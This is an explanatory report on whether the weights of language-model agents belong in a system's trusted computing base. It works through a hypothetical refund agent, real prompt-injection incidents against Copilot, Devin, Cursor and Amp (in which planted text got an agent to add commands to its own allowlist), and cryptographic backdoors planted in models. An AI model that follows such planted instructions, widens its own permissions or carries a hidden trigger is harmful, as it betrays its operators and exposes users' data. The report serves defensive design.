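# The trusted computing base of AI deployments: whether model weights can count as inside the security boundary

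## What a trusted computing base is

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the hardware, software and configuration whose failure can break the system's security policy. The policy still holds even if everything outside the TCB crashes, contains bugs or is controlled by an attacker. Engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for military computers with many users, and the term is now common in security engineering.

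The idea now matters for agents too. An agent is a language model that ordinary software calls in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email or paying out money. The model's response to an input depends on its weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and on the inference code that runs them. No programmer wrote those numbers, and nobody can review them the way they would review source code. Anyone who designs or approves such a deployment therefore has to ask whether the system's security depends on the weights, as designers have long asked about other components.

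A policy here is a set of security invariants, statements that must hold in every run, whatever the inputs, such as "No clerk can open another department's payroll." "The system is secure" is too vague to be an invariant because it doesn't define what would count as a breach.

### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. No system on the market could stop users from reading data they weren't cleared to see, so the Air Force paid for separate machines or cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine. Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's work on the problem in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* and guessed that a solution might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the computers that handled classified data.

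The panel worried mainly about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program that takes control of the operating system. Guards and encrypted telephone lines don't stop this person, who already has access to the system, so the defence must be part of whatever controls the running of programs.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which controls how "subjects" (users and the programs running on their behalf) access "objects" (the files, devices and programs they want to reach). A table records which kinds of access (read, write or execute) the policy allows each subject to have to each object. Whenever a subject tries to access an object, the monitor consults the table and permits or refuses the attempt. The report required any real mechanism that implements this to be tamper-proof, always invoked by the system, and small enough for people to analyse and test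 completely.

The monitor must be tamper-proof because an attacker who can rewrite it can disable its checks. It must always be invoked because, Anderson argued, if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and fully analysable. It must be small enough to analyse because the system's security depends entirely on it, and if nobody can establish that it works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying anything.

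The report applied this to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a user's program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check switched off. The operating system itself could be considered the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and several teams of friendly attackers had already broken into it.

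### From the monitor to the base

The term "trusted computing base" came into use at the end of the 1970s. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at the research organisation MITRE, defined it as the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system, and treated it as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. The three requirements reappear there as completeness, self-protection and verifiability. The specification adds a clear statement of the benefit. Because the base contains all the security mechanisms, a proof that the base is correct implies that the rest of the system will conform to the policy too, so nobody has to examine the rest. Nibaldi therefore advised designers to keep out of the base any operation that is not strictly about security, and discouraged them from putting other code inside even to make it run faster.

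Some programs need permission to break the general rule. Nibaldi's example is a process that lowers the classification of a passage taken from a secret document when the passage itself is not secret. Such a process belongs to the trusted computing base and needs a separate model of the violations it may commit. The proof gets harder as the process does more.

The US Department of Defense (1985) then made the concept official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which replaced a first version of August 1983. The book graded commercial systems in four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection). Because it had to grade products as they were, including large operating systems with no compact monitor, it broadened the term. In the Orange Book, the TCB is whatever enforces the policy, which may be a small security kernel, a filter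 in front of the system, or the whole system. A product can therefore have a TCB that fails Anderson's third requirement. This usage has lasted, and under it every system with a policy to enforce has a TCB, so the useful question is what the TCB contains.

Two details in the Department of Defense criteria matter for systems that handle money or customer records. First, the definition makes enforcement depend on both the mechanisms and administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Configuration counts as part of the base because even a flawless monitor will enforce the wrong policy if its table contains a wrong entry. Second, the criteria cover policies that only make sense at the level of the application. An operating system manages files and processes, not invoices, so if a policy concerns invoices, the base includes the part of the application that enforces it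 and everything in the operating system on which that part relies.

### Trusted, trustworthy and small

In this literature, a component is trusted if security depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it deserves that trust. People new to the term "trusted" often mistake it for praise. GCOS III was trusted, because every secret on the machine depended on it, but it was not trustworthy. A carefully verified program can be trustworthy without being trusted, if no security rule depends on what it does. If a component is trusted but not trustworthy, a designer can either collect the missing evidence or change the design so that security no longer depends on the component.

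The size of a trusted computing base affects how hard it is to collect the evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explained why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, in a list of design principles that security courses still teach. Users will complain about a bug in a payroll calculation by the end of the month, but normal use won't expose a missing permission check, because ordinary users don't try to open files they have no right to. Someone therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which works only if the mechanism is small and simple.

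Testing does not get around this. The Department of Defense criteria discuss systems whose makers added security afterwards, so that the TCB extends over much of the whole. Test results are then the best available guide to how trustworthy the system is. But no test procedure for something as complex as a computer system is truly exhaustive, the criteria continue, and a later attack may always succeed where the earlier ones failed. Such systems go into the lower classes for that reason. Anderson had been blunter about hired attack teams. Their results depend heavily on who is on the team, and when a team fails to break in, all one can conclude is that the security of the system is unknown. (No team known to the panel had failed.)

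Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles recur throughout this report: complete mediation and least privilege. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. It also makes remembered results of earlier checks suspect, because a permission may have been revoked since. Least privilege means that every program and every user operates with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and helps with auditing. If only two programs can reach the payment system, someone investigating a wrong payment has only those two to examine.

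According to Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Least privilege limits the damage from a breach, but guaranteeing that a given breach cannot happen requires a simple mechanism that checks every access.

### Moving a component out of the base

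Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, gave perhaps the easiest definition to work with. The TCB is a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. They were building a system spread over many machines, not all equally reliable, and had a practical interest in keeping the TCB small. One of their examples is a signed message stored in an untrusted place.

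Suppose a company's head office keeps a list of its suppliers' bank accounts, and its branches download the list from a rented server before they pay anyone. The invariant is that branches pay only into accounts that head office has approved. As it stands, the server, its administrators and the network in between are all inside the base, because any of them could change an account number and cause the branches to pay a thief.

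Suppose head office now signs the list. It computes a digital signature from the file and a private key that never leaves the office, and each branch checks the signature with the matching public key before using the file. If someone on the server changes a single digit, the check fails and the branch discards the list. The server is no longer part of the trusted computing base, even though nobody has improved it. The base now consists of the private key and the people who use it, the checking code, the branches' copies of the public key, and the machines on which all this runs.

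Lampson and colleagues applied the same approach to access decisions generally. Finding the evidence that a user may open a file can mean searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check that the evidence justifies the access. Only that algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys have to be in the trusted computing base. The search can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, provided that checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

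The server is still in the base for some invariants, because whether a component belongs to the base depends on the invariant. If branches must pay only into accounts with *current* approval, the server can break that rule by handing out last month's list. The old signature is still valid, since a signature shows who signed a file but not whether a newer one exists. The server therefore stays in the base until the list carries an expiry date that the branches check, and even then branches can pay into a withdrawn account until that date. If the list must stay confidential, the server is in the base whether or not the list is signed, because it can read every line.

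Lampson and colleagues also corrected the usual definition, including their own, under which components outside the base can fail without affecting security. This is not quite true, because if the rented server goes down, the branches cannot pay anybody. A designer can ask for a fail-secure system, in which the failure of an untrusted component may cause the system to deny an access it should have granted, but not to grant one it should have denied.

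Saltzer and Schroeder had already given a reason to prefer errors in that direction. If access requires explicit permission, a mistake in the mechanism tends to cause a refusal, and the person refused soon complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists what to forbid tends to allow access that should be blocked, which can go unnoticed for years.

Fail-secure systems can refuse legitimate requests, a drawback the 1992 paper acknowledges by leaving availability out of its scope. A wrong refusal that is a nuisance in a payroll office may be a disaster in an emergency ward. If the policy requires something to happen, such as "a doctor on duty can always open the patient's chart", then every component that can block access to the chart is back inside the base for that requirement.

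### One turn of an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input and carries out its requests, which are known as tool calls. For example, a hypothetical refund agent for a shop reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email. One turn of its loop runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive. It contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and its parameters, the record of earlier turns, and the text of the customer's ticket. The harness joins these into one long sequence and converts it into tokens, numbered fragments of text about the size of a short word.
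2. The inference code runs the sequence through the weights, which yields a probability for every possible next token. The code picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until a stop token comes up.
3. The harness parses the new text. If part of it has the form of a tool call, with the name of a tool and its arguments (look up order 5512, say), the harness runs the corresponding function. It uses credentials that the harness holds. The model has produced only text, and the text becomes an act when the harness executes it.
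4. The harness appends the result, here the order record, to the context, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the output contains no further tool call.

The weak point is in the first step. A conventional program keeps the programmer's instructions separate from the customer's words. It stores and displays the ticket as a value in memory, and unless there is a bug, the machine never executes it. In a model's context, the operator's instructions and the customer's ticket are parts of the same token sequence, and any token can shift the probabilities of the tokens that come after it. Harnesses mark which part is which, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency, so nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in the ticket from having the effect of a sentence in the system prompt.

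A prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a README, the introductory file of a software project. An attacker adds a line addressed to "the AI", telling it to download and run a program from the attacker's site. A coding agent that opens the project reads the line into its context. If the model includes the download in its plan, the harness downloads and runs the program with its command-line tool. The attacker only had to write something where the agent would read it, without breaking into the agent's machine or stealing a password. How often this works varies with the model and the attack, but the survey advises operators to assume that any malicious instruction that reaches the model may take effect. *Agent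 libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, also includes in its threat model an attacker who does damage without one glaring request, by getting the model to combine several actions that are each plausible on their own.

In 1970s terms, a reference monitor allows or denies a request based on the subject behind it, and complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify that subject. A model's tool call does not identify the subject. When a model's output requests a refund, the harness can detect the request but cannot determine whether the operator's instructions or a stranger's text made that output more likely.

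Recent work differs on whether the model belongs in the TCB. *Kairos* (2026) puts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine in the TCB and assumes that the agent, including its model, may be fully adversarial. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats all model output as data and never as authorization, which comes only from signed records that the surrounding infrastructure keeps. *Agent libOS* does not rely on model output to enforce policy either, though its TCB is not small, since it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when they approve something. The survey, by contrast, lists "core model weights and system prompt" as the first item in the TCB. Yet *SoK* also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose outputs need validation before anything executes them. These descriptions can both be right, but probably not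 for the same rule. If ordinary code completely checks every output against a rule, bad weights cannot break that rule, so the weights are outside the TCB for that rule.

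## How to decide whether the model is inside it

Whether the model belongs to the TCB depends on the rule, so a designer has to decide separately for each one. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the security policy as invariants. Each should be clear enough that two people reading the log of a run would agree on whether the run broke it.
2. List the components each invariant relies on. Start from the act that would break the invariant, such as a payment, and work backwards through everything that decides whether the act happens and with what details.
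3. Apply the hostile-model test to each invariant: if an attacker chose every output of the model, would the invariant still hold?
4. Record the answer with a reason. If the invariant holds, name the code or the missing permission that stops the attacker. If it doesn't, write down an output that breaks it.

If the invariant fails, the weights are inside the TCB for that invariant. If it holds, they are outside, and the operator can replace the model without repeating this part of the analysis.

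The first step, writing down the invariant, takes more care than it seems to. The rule "No refund above €200 without human approval" lets a hostile model pay out €600 as three refunds of €200. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, call such attacks compositional, because each action is allowed and the harm comes from the sequence. A shop that wants to prevent the three payments must write the invariant as a limit on total refunds per order or per customer.

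The second step produces a path from the attacker's text to the act. *SoK*, the survey of attacks on agents, scores the length of the shortest such path, with a higher score meaning more barriers. For deciding whether the model is inside the boundary, the length matters less than whether any step on the path can block the act. If a ticket passes through five models and no other check before it triggers a payment, the test assumes the attacker writes all five outputs, so no step can block the payment.

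### What the attacker in the test controls

The easiest way to picture the test is to replace the weights with a program that an attacker wrote. The program receives everything the model would receive and can output any text in every session, but it can affect the world only through the harness. Everything else works as built, except where the program's output can change it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on real agents, including one on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could run certain commands without asking, and it could edit the settings file that listed them. An attacker's planted text got the model to add commands to the list. A reviewer who read only the code that checks the list would have wrongly concluded that ordinary code decided what ran.

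A check in code may also rely on information the model made up. Suppose a refund tool rejects any amount above €200 unless a field called "approved by" contains a manager's name. The check always runs, but the model fills in the field, so an attacker who controls the model can enter a manager's name. A check passes the test only if it relies on data the model cannot write.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records the actions of agents on a personal computer, and the same question arises for it. PunkGo can hold a risky action until a human approves it. After the approval, PunkGo resubmits the action to itself with a marker that switches off the hold. So the hold passes the test only if an agent cannot put that marker in its own requests.

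"The model" in the test means every learned component whose output can affect whether the invariant holds. *SoK* suggests having a separate "critic" model review an agent's plan before the harness carries it out. For such a system, the test treats both the plan and the critic's verdict as written by the attacker. Fooling two models is usually harder than fooling one, but the test is meant to identify what the invariant depends on, and here it depends on both models.

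Why assume something so extreme, when most models follow most of their instructions? Mainly because nobody can say in advance which outputs to leave out. Christodorescu and colleagues point to attacks at the time of use that can steer a model's behaviour "in arbitrary ways", and Zhang starts from nearly the same assumption, that agents may produce arbitrary output. It also makes the analysis easier, because a reviewer who allows every output doesn't have to understand the model at all. *SoK* proposes a formal version as a research direction, in which a program that checks designs treats each model output as a free choice and looks for any sequence of choices that breaks a rule. (On long tasks the number of sequences explodes.)

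A failed test shows only that the €200 limit depended on the model. The model may still respect the limit on every ticket for a year, because the test does not predict how it will behave. How far to trust a guarantee that depends on the model is a separate question.

### The refund agent

The refund agent from the previous section is a useful case because its rules are ordinary ones and differ in kind. The shop wants five invariants to hold:

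1. No refund above €200 without human approval.
2. A ticket gives access only to its own customer's data.
3. Customer data goes only to the address on file.
4. Payment keys never leave their store.
5. Refunds go only to customers whose account of the problem merits one.

The quickest way to build it is to write the five rules into the system prompt in plain English. Below them, the developer pastes the key for the payment provider and a login that can read the whole order database. The model has three tools. One runs any query on the database, one requests refunds of any amount on any order from the payment provider, and one sends any text to any email address. The model copies the key or the login into each call that needs it. For refunds above €200, the prompt instructs the model to email a manager and wait for approval. The harness checks that each call has the right form and then carries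 it out.

| Invariant | What upholds it in the naive design | What the attacker's program can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund above €200 without human approval | A sentence in the prompt | Request a refund of €5,000 without asking anyone | Fails: model inside the TCB |
| 2. A ticket gives access only to its own customer's data | A sentence in the prompt | Query the orders of every other customer | Fails: model inside the TCB |
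| 3. Customer data goes only to the address on file | A sentence in the prompt | Email an order history to a stranger | Fails: model inside the TCB |
| 4. Payment keys never leave their store | Nothing | Email the key to a stranger | Already broken before the model responds |
| 5. Refunds go only to customers whose account merits one | A sentence in the prompt and the model's reading of the ticket | Refund someone whose ticket says only "hello" | Fails: model inside the TCB |

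In the fourth row, unlike the others, the invariant is broken however well the model behaves, because the developer took the key out of its store when pasting it into the prompt. The design leaves only a weaker rule to the model, that the key should go no further. A team that tests only the model's behaviour could miss the broken invariant, because a well-behaved model never repeats the key and so passes every test.

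For the third invariant, the list of components has to include every way data can get out, and there is usually more than the obvious one. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which the app displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. Fetching the image sent the data to the attacker's server. The refund agent's emails could carry such an image too. The message would go to the right customer, but the customer's mail program would send the order history to someone else when it loaded the image.

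The fifth invariant doesn't fit the first step of the procedure neatly. Two experienced employees would agree about most tickets but not all, so some breaches are arguable, though a refund for "hello" is a breach on any reading. The invariant also covers only what the customer says, so a customer who invents a convincing story about a broken kettle cheats the shop without breaking it.

The TCB here includes the model, the harness, the database, the payment provider and the system prompt. But anyone who can write to the shop can add text to the model's input, so the naive design makes four of its five rules depend on a component that strangers can try to steer.

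Real products have come close to this design. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a message with a hidden prompt that took control of Microsoft 365 Copilot when the user asked for something like a summary. Copilot then searched for sensitive material, such as the user's emails, and put it in a harmless-looking link that sent it to the attacker when the user clicked. Text on a web page got Devin, a coding agent, to send out secrets from its working environment using its own command-line and browsing tools. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, leaked credentials after reading a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had already switched off the step that required human confirmation, which left the model to enforce the rule.

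### Why the answer belongs to an invariant

Suppose the shop has a sixth rule, that only its buyers can change prices. The price list is in a different system, which the agent's tools can't reach and its two credentials can't open. The attacker's program can't change a price, so even in the naive design the model is outside the TCB for this rule. The program can email a buyer and ask for a lower price, but then a buyer has changed the price. The same weights in the same deployment are therefore inside the TCB for the €200 limit and outside it for the price list. A design document that gives a single answer for the whole system obscures either a rule that depends on the model or a rule that doesn't.

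If the shop also promised every customer a reply within two days, and only the agent sent replies, the model would be inside the trusted computing base for that promise too, because a hostile model could break the promise by not replying.

Each answer can also go out of date. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a security assessment holds only for a given version of the TCB, set of possible requests and policy. If someone gives the refund agent a tool for editing the shop's web pages, the answer about prices needs to be reviewed, even if the model and the price rule haven't changed. The record should therefore include the tools and permissions each answer depends on. *SoK* recommends keeping versions and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of prompts, policies and tool descriptions, which would show when an answer is out of date.

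### Where the literature puts the model

*SoK* counts the model as part of the TCB, and Christodorescu and colleagues likewise write that in many AI systems the model "becomes a central part of the TCB". Sharma and Shah put it outside, along with retrieval models, summarizers and classifiers. They keep inside only the policy engine, the layer that carries out tool calls, the sandbox controls, the audit log and similar components. Zhang puts the PunkGo kernel inside and every agent outside.

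Much of this difference comes from how the papers use the term. Christodorescu and colleagues mostly use it to describe products like Copilot, where they find that security depended on the model. Sharma and Shah use it to propose an architecture, and they list the parts that a builder should make security depend on. Both can be right about the same model. For example, the naive refund agent's security does depend on the model, but its developer has not followed Sharma and Shah's recommendations.

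Zhang treats the model's placement as an observation about AIOS, an earlier system for running agents, and as a design decision for PunkGo. A table in the paper lists the language model as AIOS's TCB, which sounds like an accusation, but the text later explains that the label describes where AIOS's security boundary ends. It does not mean that the AIOS team deliberately trusted the model.

Christodorescu and colleagues define the TCB in yet another way, as a component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence. By that definition the model in Copilot was not in the TCB, since a stranger's message took control of it, but the same paper says that it was. The two statements are consistent only if the definition is a requirement, much like Anderson's demand that a monitor be tamper-proof, and the remark about Copilot is a finding that the product didn't meet it. Older security writing would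 call the model trusted but not trustworthy.

Using the definition to sort components would be harmful. A reviewer who excluded from the TCB everything an attacker can influence would exclude the model, and would then have no reason to ask which rules depend on it.

A design can also fail when it is implemented, so the components it places outside the TCB need testing too. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that some policy decisions, such as whether a document contains sensitive data, may need a learned classifier. They keep the classifier outside the TCB and say that deterministic enforcement then applies to its output. But if the classifier labels a customer list "not sensitive" and the code lets it through, the attacker in the test can break the rule by controlling the label. The classifier is therefore inside the TCB for that rule, even though the design places it outside. Sharma and Shah also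 warn that when the control layer runs as ordinary software on an unmodified operating system, an agent with its own network access can bypass it. Their remedy is to force all traffic through the control layer with operating-system and network controls, which then belong to the TCB as well.

PunkGo passes for only some invariants. Its log is a chain of entries covered by a cryptographic summary, so if an old entry is changed, the log no longer matches the summary. Zhang altered a stored entry without going through the kernel, and the check detected the change. In another test, an agent with permission to modify files in one folder submitted actions outside it, and the kernel rejected them. An agent cannot rewrite committed entries through the kernel, even if a hostile model drives it.

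But the agent, not the kernel, runs the commands and reports the results, and the kernel checks the form of each report without checking whether it is true. The log therefore passes the test as a record of what the agent reported, but not as a record of what happened. Such a kernel cannot enforce a rule like the €200 limit if the agent can call the payment provider itself and report the payment afterwards, or not at all. Even the record of reports depends on the agent's permissions, because Zhang excludes attackers with full administrator rights, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the whole log. A hostile model becomes such an attacker if the owner lets the agent run commands with those rights.

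That leaves the listing in *SoK*, which elsewhere calls the model an "untrusted proposer" and an "untrusted planner". The survey defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security, so we can check the weights against that definition. One of its example rules is that an agent never deletes anything outside a certain folder. Suppose the agent can delete files only through a tool that works out where each requested path really leads and refuses any that lead outside the folder. An attacker who replaces the weights still can't make the agent delete files outside it. For this rule, neither the weights nor the system prompt meets the survey's definition.

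The survey's list is still correct for other rules. The survey also calls for agents to produce no disallowed content, and a path check cannot determine whether a page of advice is harmful. It recommends the critic model to catch harmful meaning that fixed checks miss. The aim of using both is to lower the rate of unsafe actions, not to rule them out. If a rule relies on a critic's judgement, the critic's weights are in the TCB. So the list is wrong as a claim about every rule, but right about systems in which some of the important rules depend on a model, which are probably the systems the survey is meant to cover.

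One substantive disagreement is over how many rules ordinary code can check. Sharma and Shah assume that there is a policy to compare each tool call with, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that there always is. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers keep track of their work. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request, and it has to change when the user next asks for a summary of the issue. If a model works out the policy from the request, the rule depends on a model again. It is also hard to write rules for agents that work by clicks and keystrokes, since nobody can sensibly write a rule about refunds in terms of mouse positions.

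The refund agent is an easier case than the browser agent. The shop knows its rules before the first ticket arrives, and the agent's tools take amounts and addresses as separate values that code can read. The first four invariants are therefore good candidates to enforce in code rather than through the model. The fifth looks much more like the GitLab problem, because what counts as a good reason depends on what the customer wrote.

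### Protecting the weights and relying on them

"Inside the security boundary" can also mean that the weights are an asset, which a company protects from theft and alteration and which may have been very expensive to train. Whether security relies on how the model behaves is a separate question, and people who agree about one can easily misunderstand each other about the other.

The appendix to Christodorescu and colleagues' paper treats two different properties as one. It defines the TCB as the code and data whose integrity and confidentiality an attacker cannot affect, then restates this as the parts that operate correctly under attack. A file of weights in a well-guarded data centre meets the first definition, because no outsider can read or change it. It doesn't meet the second, because a prompt injection can change the model's output without changing the weights.

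Whether a model's weights need to be kept secret is a separate question from whether a shop's security depends on them. If the shop runs a model that anyone can download, the weights don't need to be kept secret, but in the naive design the security of every customer's data still depends on how the model responds to a ticket. If the shop rents an expensive proprietary model and uses it only to draft replies that a clerk reads and sends, stealing the weights would seriously harm their owner but not the shop's customers.

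The two questions affect each other. If a rule depends on the model, someone who can alter the weights can break the rule, so the integrity of the file matters even if its secrecy doesn't. *SoK* lists such tampering as an attacker goal, although it doesn't list the weights as an asset. Secrecy can matter a little too. Christodorescu and colleagues cite injection attacks that succeeded with access to the model's internals and others that succeeded without it, so hiding the weights blocks only the first kind.

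Some invariants are about the weights themselves, for example that they never leave their owner's servers. Here the weights are like a secret document on one of Anderson's computers, which the monitor guards but which is not part of the monitor. The hostile-model test still applies. If the model can run commands on the machine that stores its weights, and that machine can reach the internet, an attacker who chooses the model's outputs could include a command that copies the weights out.

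Even if the shop perfectly secured the refund agent's weights and verified them before every ticket, all five rows of the table would stay the same.

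## What signing and attestation prove about model weights

There is a good case for treating the refund agent's weights as an ordinary trusted component. They are a file that doesn't change from one ticket to the next. The developer can sign the file, the shop can check the signature at every start, and together they can make the file readable only on hardware that has proved what software it runs. Few of the databases and operating systems inside a trusted computing base get this much protection, so an engineer who accepts a Linux kernel as inside the boundary could reasonably ask why these weights should stay outside.

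Most of these protections come from confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a program's memory from whoever owns the machine. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Attestation is evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software and data the machine loaded. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 percent of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it.

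### From release to the first ticket

Suppose the shop runs a proprietary model on servers rented from a cloud company. The model's developer doesn't want the cloud company to copy the weights, and the shop doesn't want the cloud company to read customers' tickets. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to build a system designed to prevent both. The chain below follows that design and adds a signature on the weights.

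1. At release, the developer computes a hash of the weights, signs it and encrypts the file. The decryption key goes to a key-management service, which hands out keys only under a written policy. Someone who alters the file in storage now causes a mismatch with the signed hash, and someone who steals it can't read it.
2. When the rented machine starts, a security chip hashes each layer of software, from the boot code up to the program that will load the model. This is measured boot. It doesn't stop the wrong software from running, but the wrong software produces a different hash.
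3. The loading program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The cloud company's administrators and operating system can't read it. The weights also have to reach the GPU, which is a separate device. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, accept encrypted data, decrypt it only in their own private memory and switch off their debugging features.
4. The hardware puts the hashes from measured boot into an attestation document, together with a fresh public key from the enclave, and signs the document. The key-management service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its approved list. This excludes impostor machines and modified loaders.
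5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key, so only that enclave can use it. The loader decrypts the weights, and the agent can take its first ticket.

The fourth step has a gap because the guide recommends a generic loader that can run many different models, so the hashes in the attestation document identify the loader and not the weights. For the chain to prove which weights are running, the loader must also check the file against the developer's signature, and that check must be in the code that the hardware measured. The loader should check the version too, because last year's model still has a valid signature and may have a weakness that the developer has since fixed.

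The chain also depends on whoever can edit the key policy. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at the cloud company, changes the policy to allow their own requests, and decrypts the weights without touching the enclave. An attacker could also exploit an old enclave with a known flaw if it is still on the approved list.

### What the chain leaves open

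NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its documentation for confidential virtual machines, says these machines protect against a host administrator who tries to read memory, an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk, and ordinary debugging tools. They don't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, an application that logs customers' data, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels (such as leaks through timing), or physical attack. The cloud company can also still switch the machine off.

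Several items on that list involve software that the hardware measured correctly. If the parties approved a malicious image, the attestation will be accurate, but the image will still be malicious. The same is true of the weights. The chain can prove which weights computed a response, but the response also depends on the input, and strangers write part of the refund agent's input.

Forough and colleagues list nine security goals for confidential computing in agents, and call them "intentionally narrower than full agent safety". One of them is tool-call integrity, which means that nobody who controls the infrastructure can alter a tool call in transit. If a ticket leads the model to request a €5,000 refund, tool-call integrity ensures that the payment provider receives a request for exactly €5,000. NVIDIA assigns authorization to the application's developer, so the person who built the agent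 is responsible for the €200 limit.

The word "attestation" adds to the confusion because people in AI governance use it more broadly. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A manager who hears that a model is "attested" might therefore think that someone has vouched for its behaviour, when the hardware has only signed some hashes. An enclave could combine both senses by running tests on the weights and signing the score. This would stop a vendor from quoting another model's results, but the score would still cover only the test inputs.

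### Anderson's requirements applied to weights

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse completely. Weights do well on the first requirement. Within the limits that NVIDIA lists, the chain keeps outsiders from changing them, and running the model doesn't change them either.

Whether the system always invokes the model depends on the harness. In the naive refund agent, the model makes the requests and nothing checks them. The developer could add a second model to judge every refund and use ordinary code to block any payment without its verdict. The second requirement would then hold because of the code.

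Weights fail the third requirement. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for comparison. It describes a system that puts an agent and its model into separately attested virtual machines. The Arm processor design it uses removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base and relies instead on a monitor of about 27,000 lines. The hypervisor is roughly as large as GCOS III, the operating system that Anderson's panel found far too big to analyse. Even 27,000 lines are a lot of work to review, but a programmer wrote each of them for a reason that a reviewer can check.

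No rule exists for what value a single weight may have. Its effect depends on billions of other weights and on the input, and nobody has a specification to compare the result with. A modest-sized model has seven billion weights, but size alone isn't the problem, because a program could easily check that many account balances against a rule for valid balances.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the person who planted it can choose a trigger that no tester will try. A model with a backdoor can therefore behave very differently on unexamined inputs than on examined ones, so an incomplete analysis may not be good enough.

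### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem for conventional software in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which the machine runs. Thompson first changed a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a second password, known only to him, while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change. So he made a second change, which caused the compiler to recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, the altered compiler translated its clean source into another compiler with both changes, and the clean source of the login program into a program that accepted his password.

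A signature on that compiler would have been valid, and it would have proved to each user that they had the same compiler as everyone else.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a compromised build tool as a serious risk for the loader. As one remedy, each party can build the loader separately and compare results. This catches someone who adds code during their own build, but it misses a compromised compiler that every party uses, because they all get the same compromised loader. The nearest equivalent for weights is to repeat the training, which costs as much as the first run and would reproduce a backdoor that came from the training data.

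*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses an alternative in which the trainer proves cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor.

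### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it. They prove two kinds of result about whether the bank can detect this.

The first construction works on any model, but the backdoor is hidden only from a bank that is limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Like nearly all of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The firm adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of every application as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Without the firm's private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model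 differs from the original, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Reading the weights might reveal it, because the construction isn't designed to hide the checker there.

The second result gives the bank all the weights and the training data, and it is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay as they are. One version decides by the sign of a sum:

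h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

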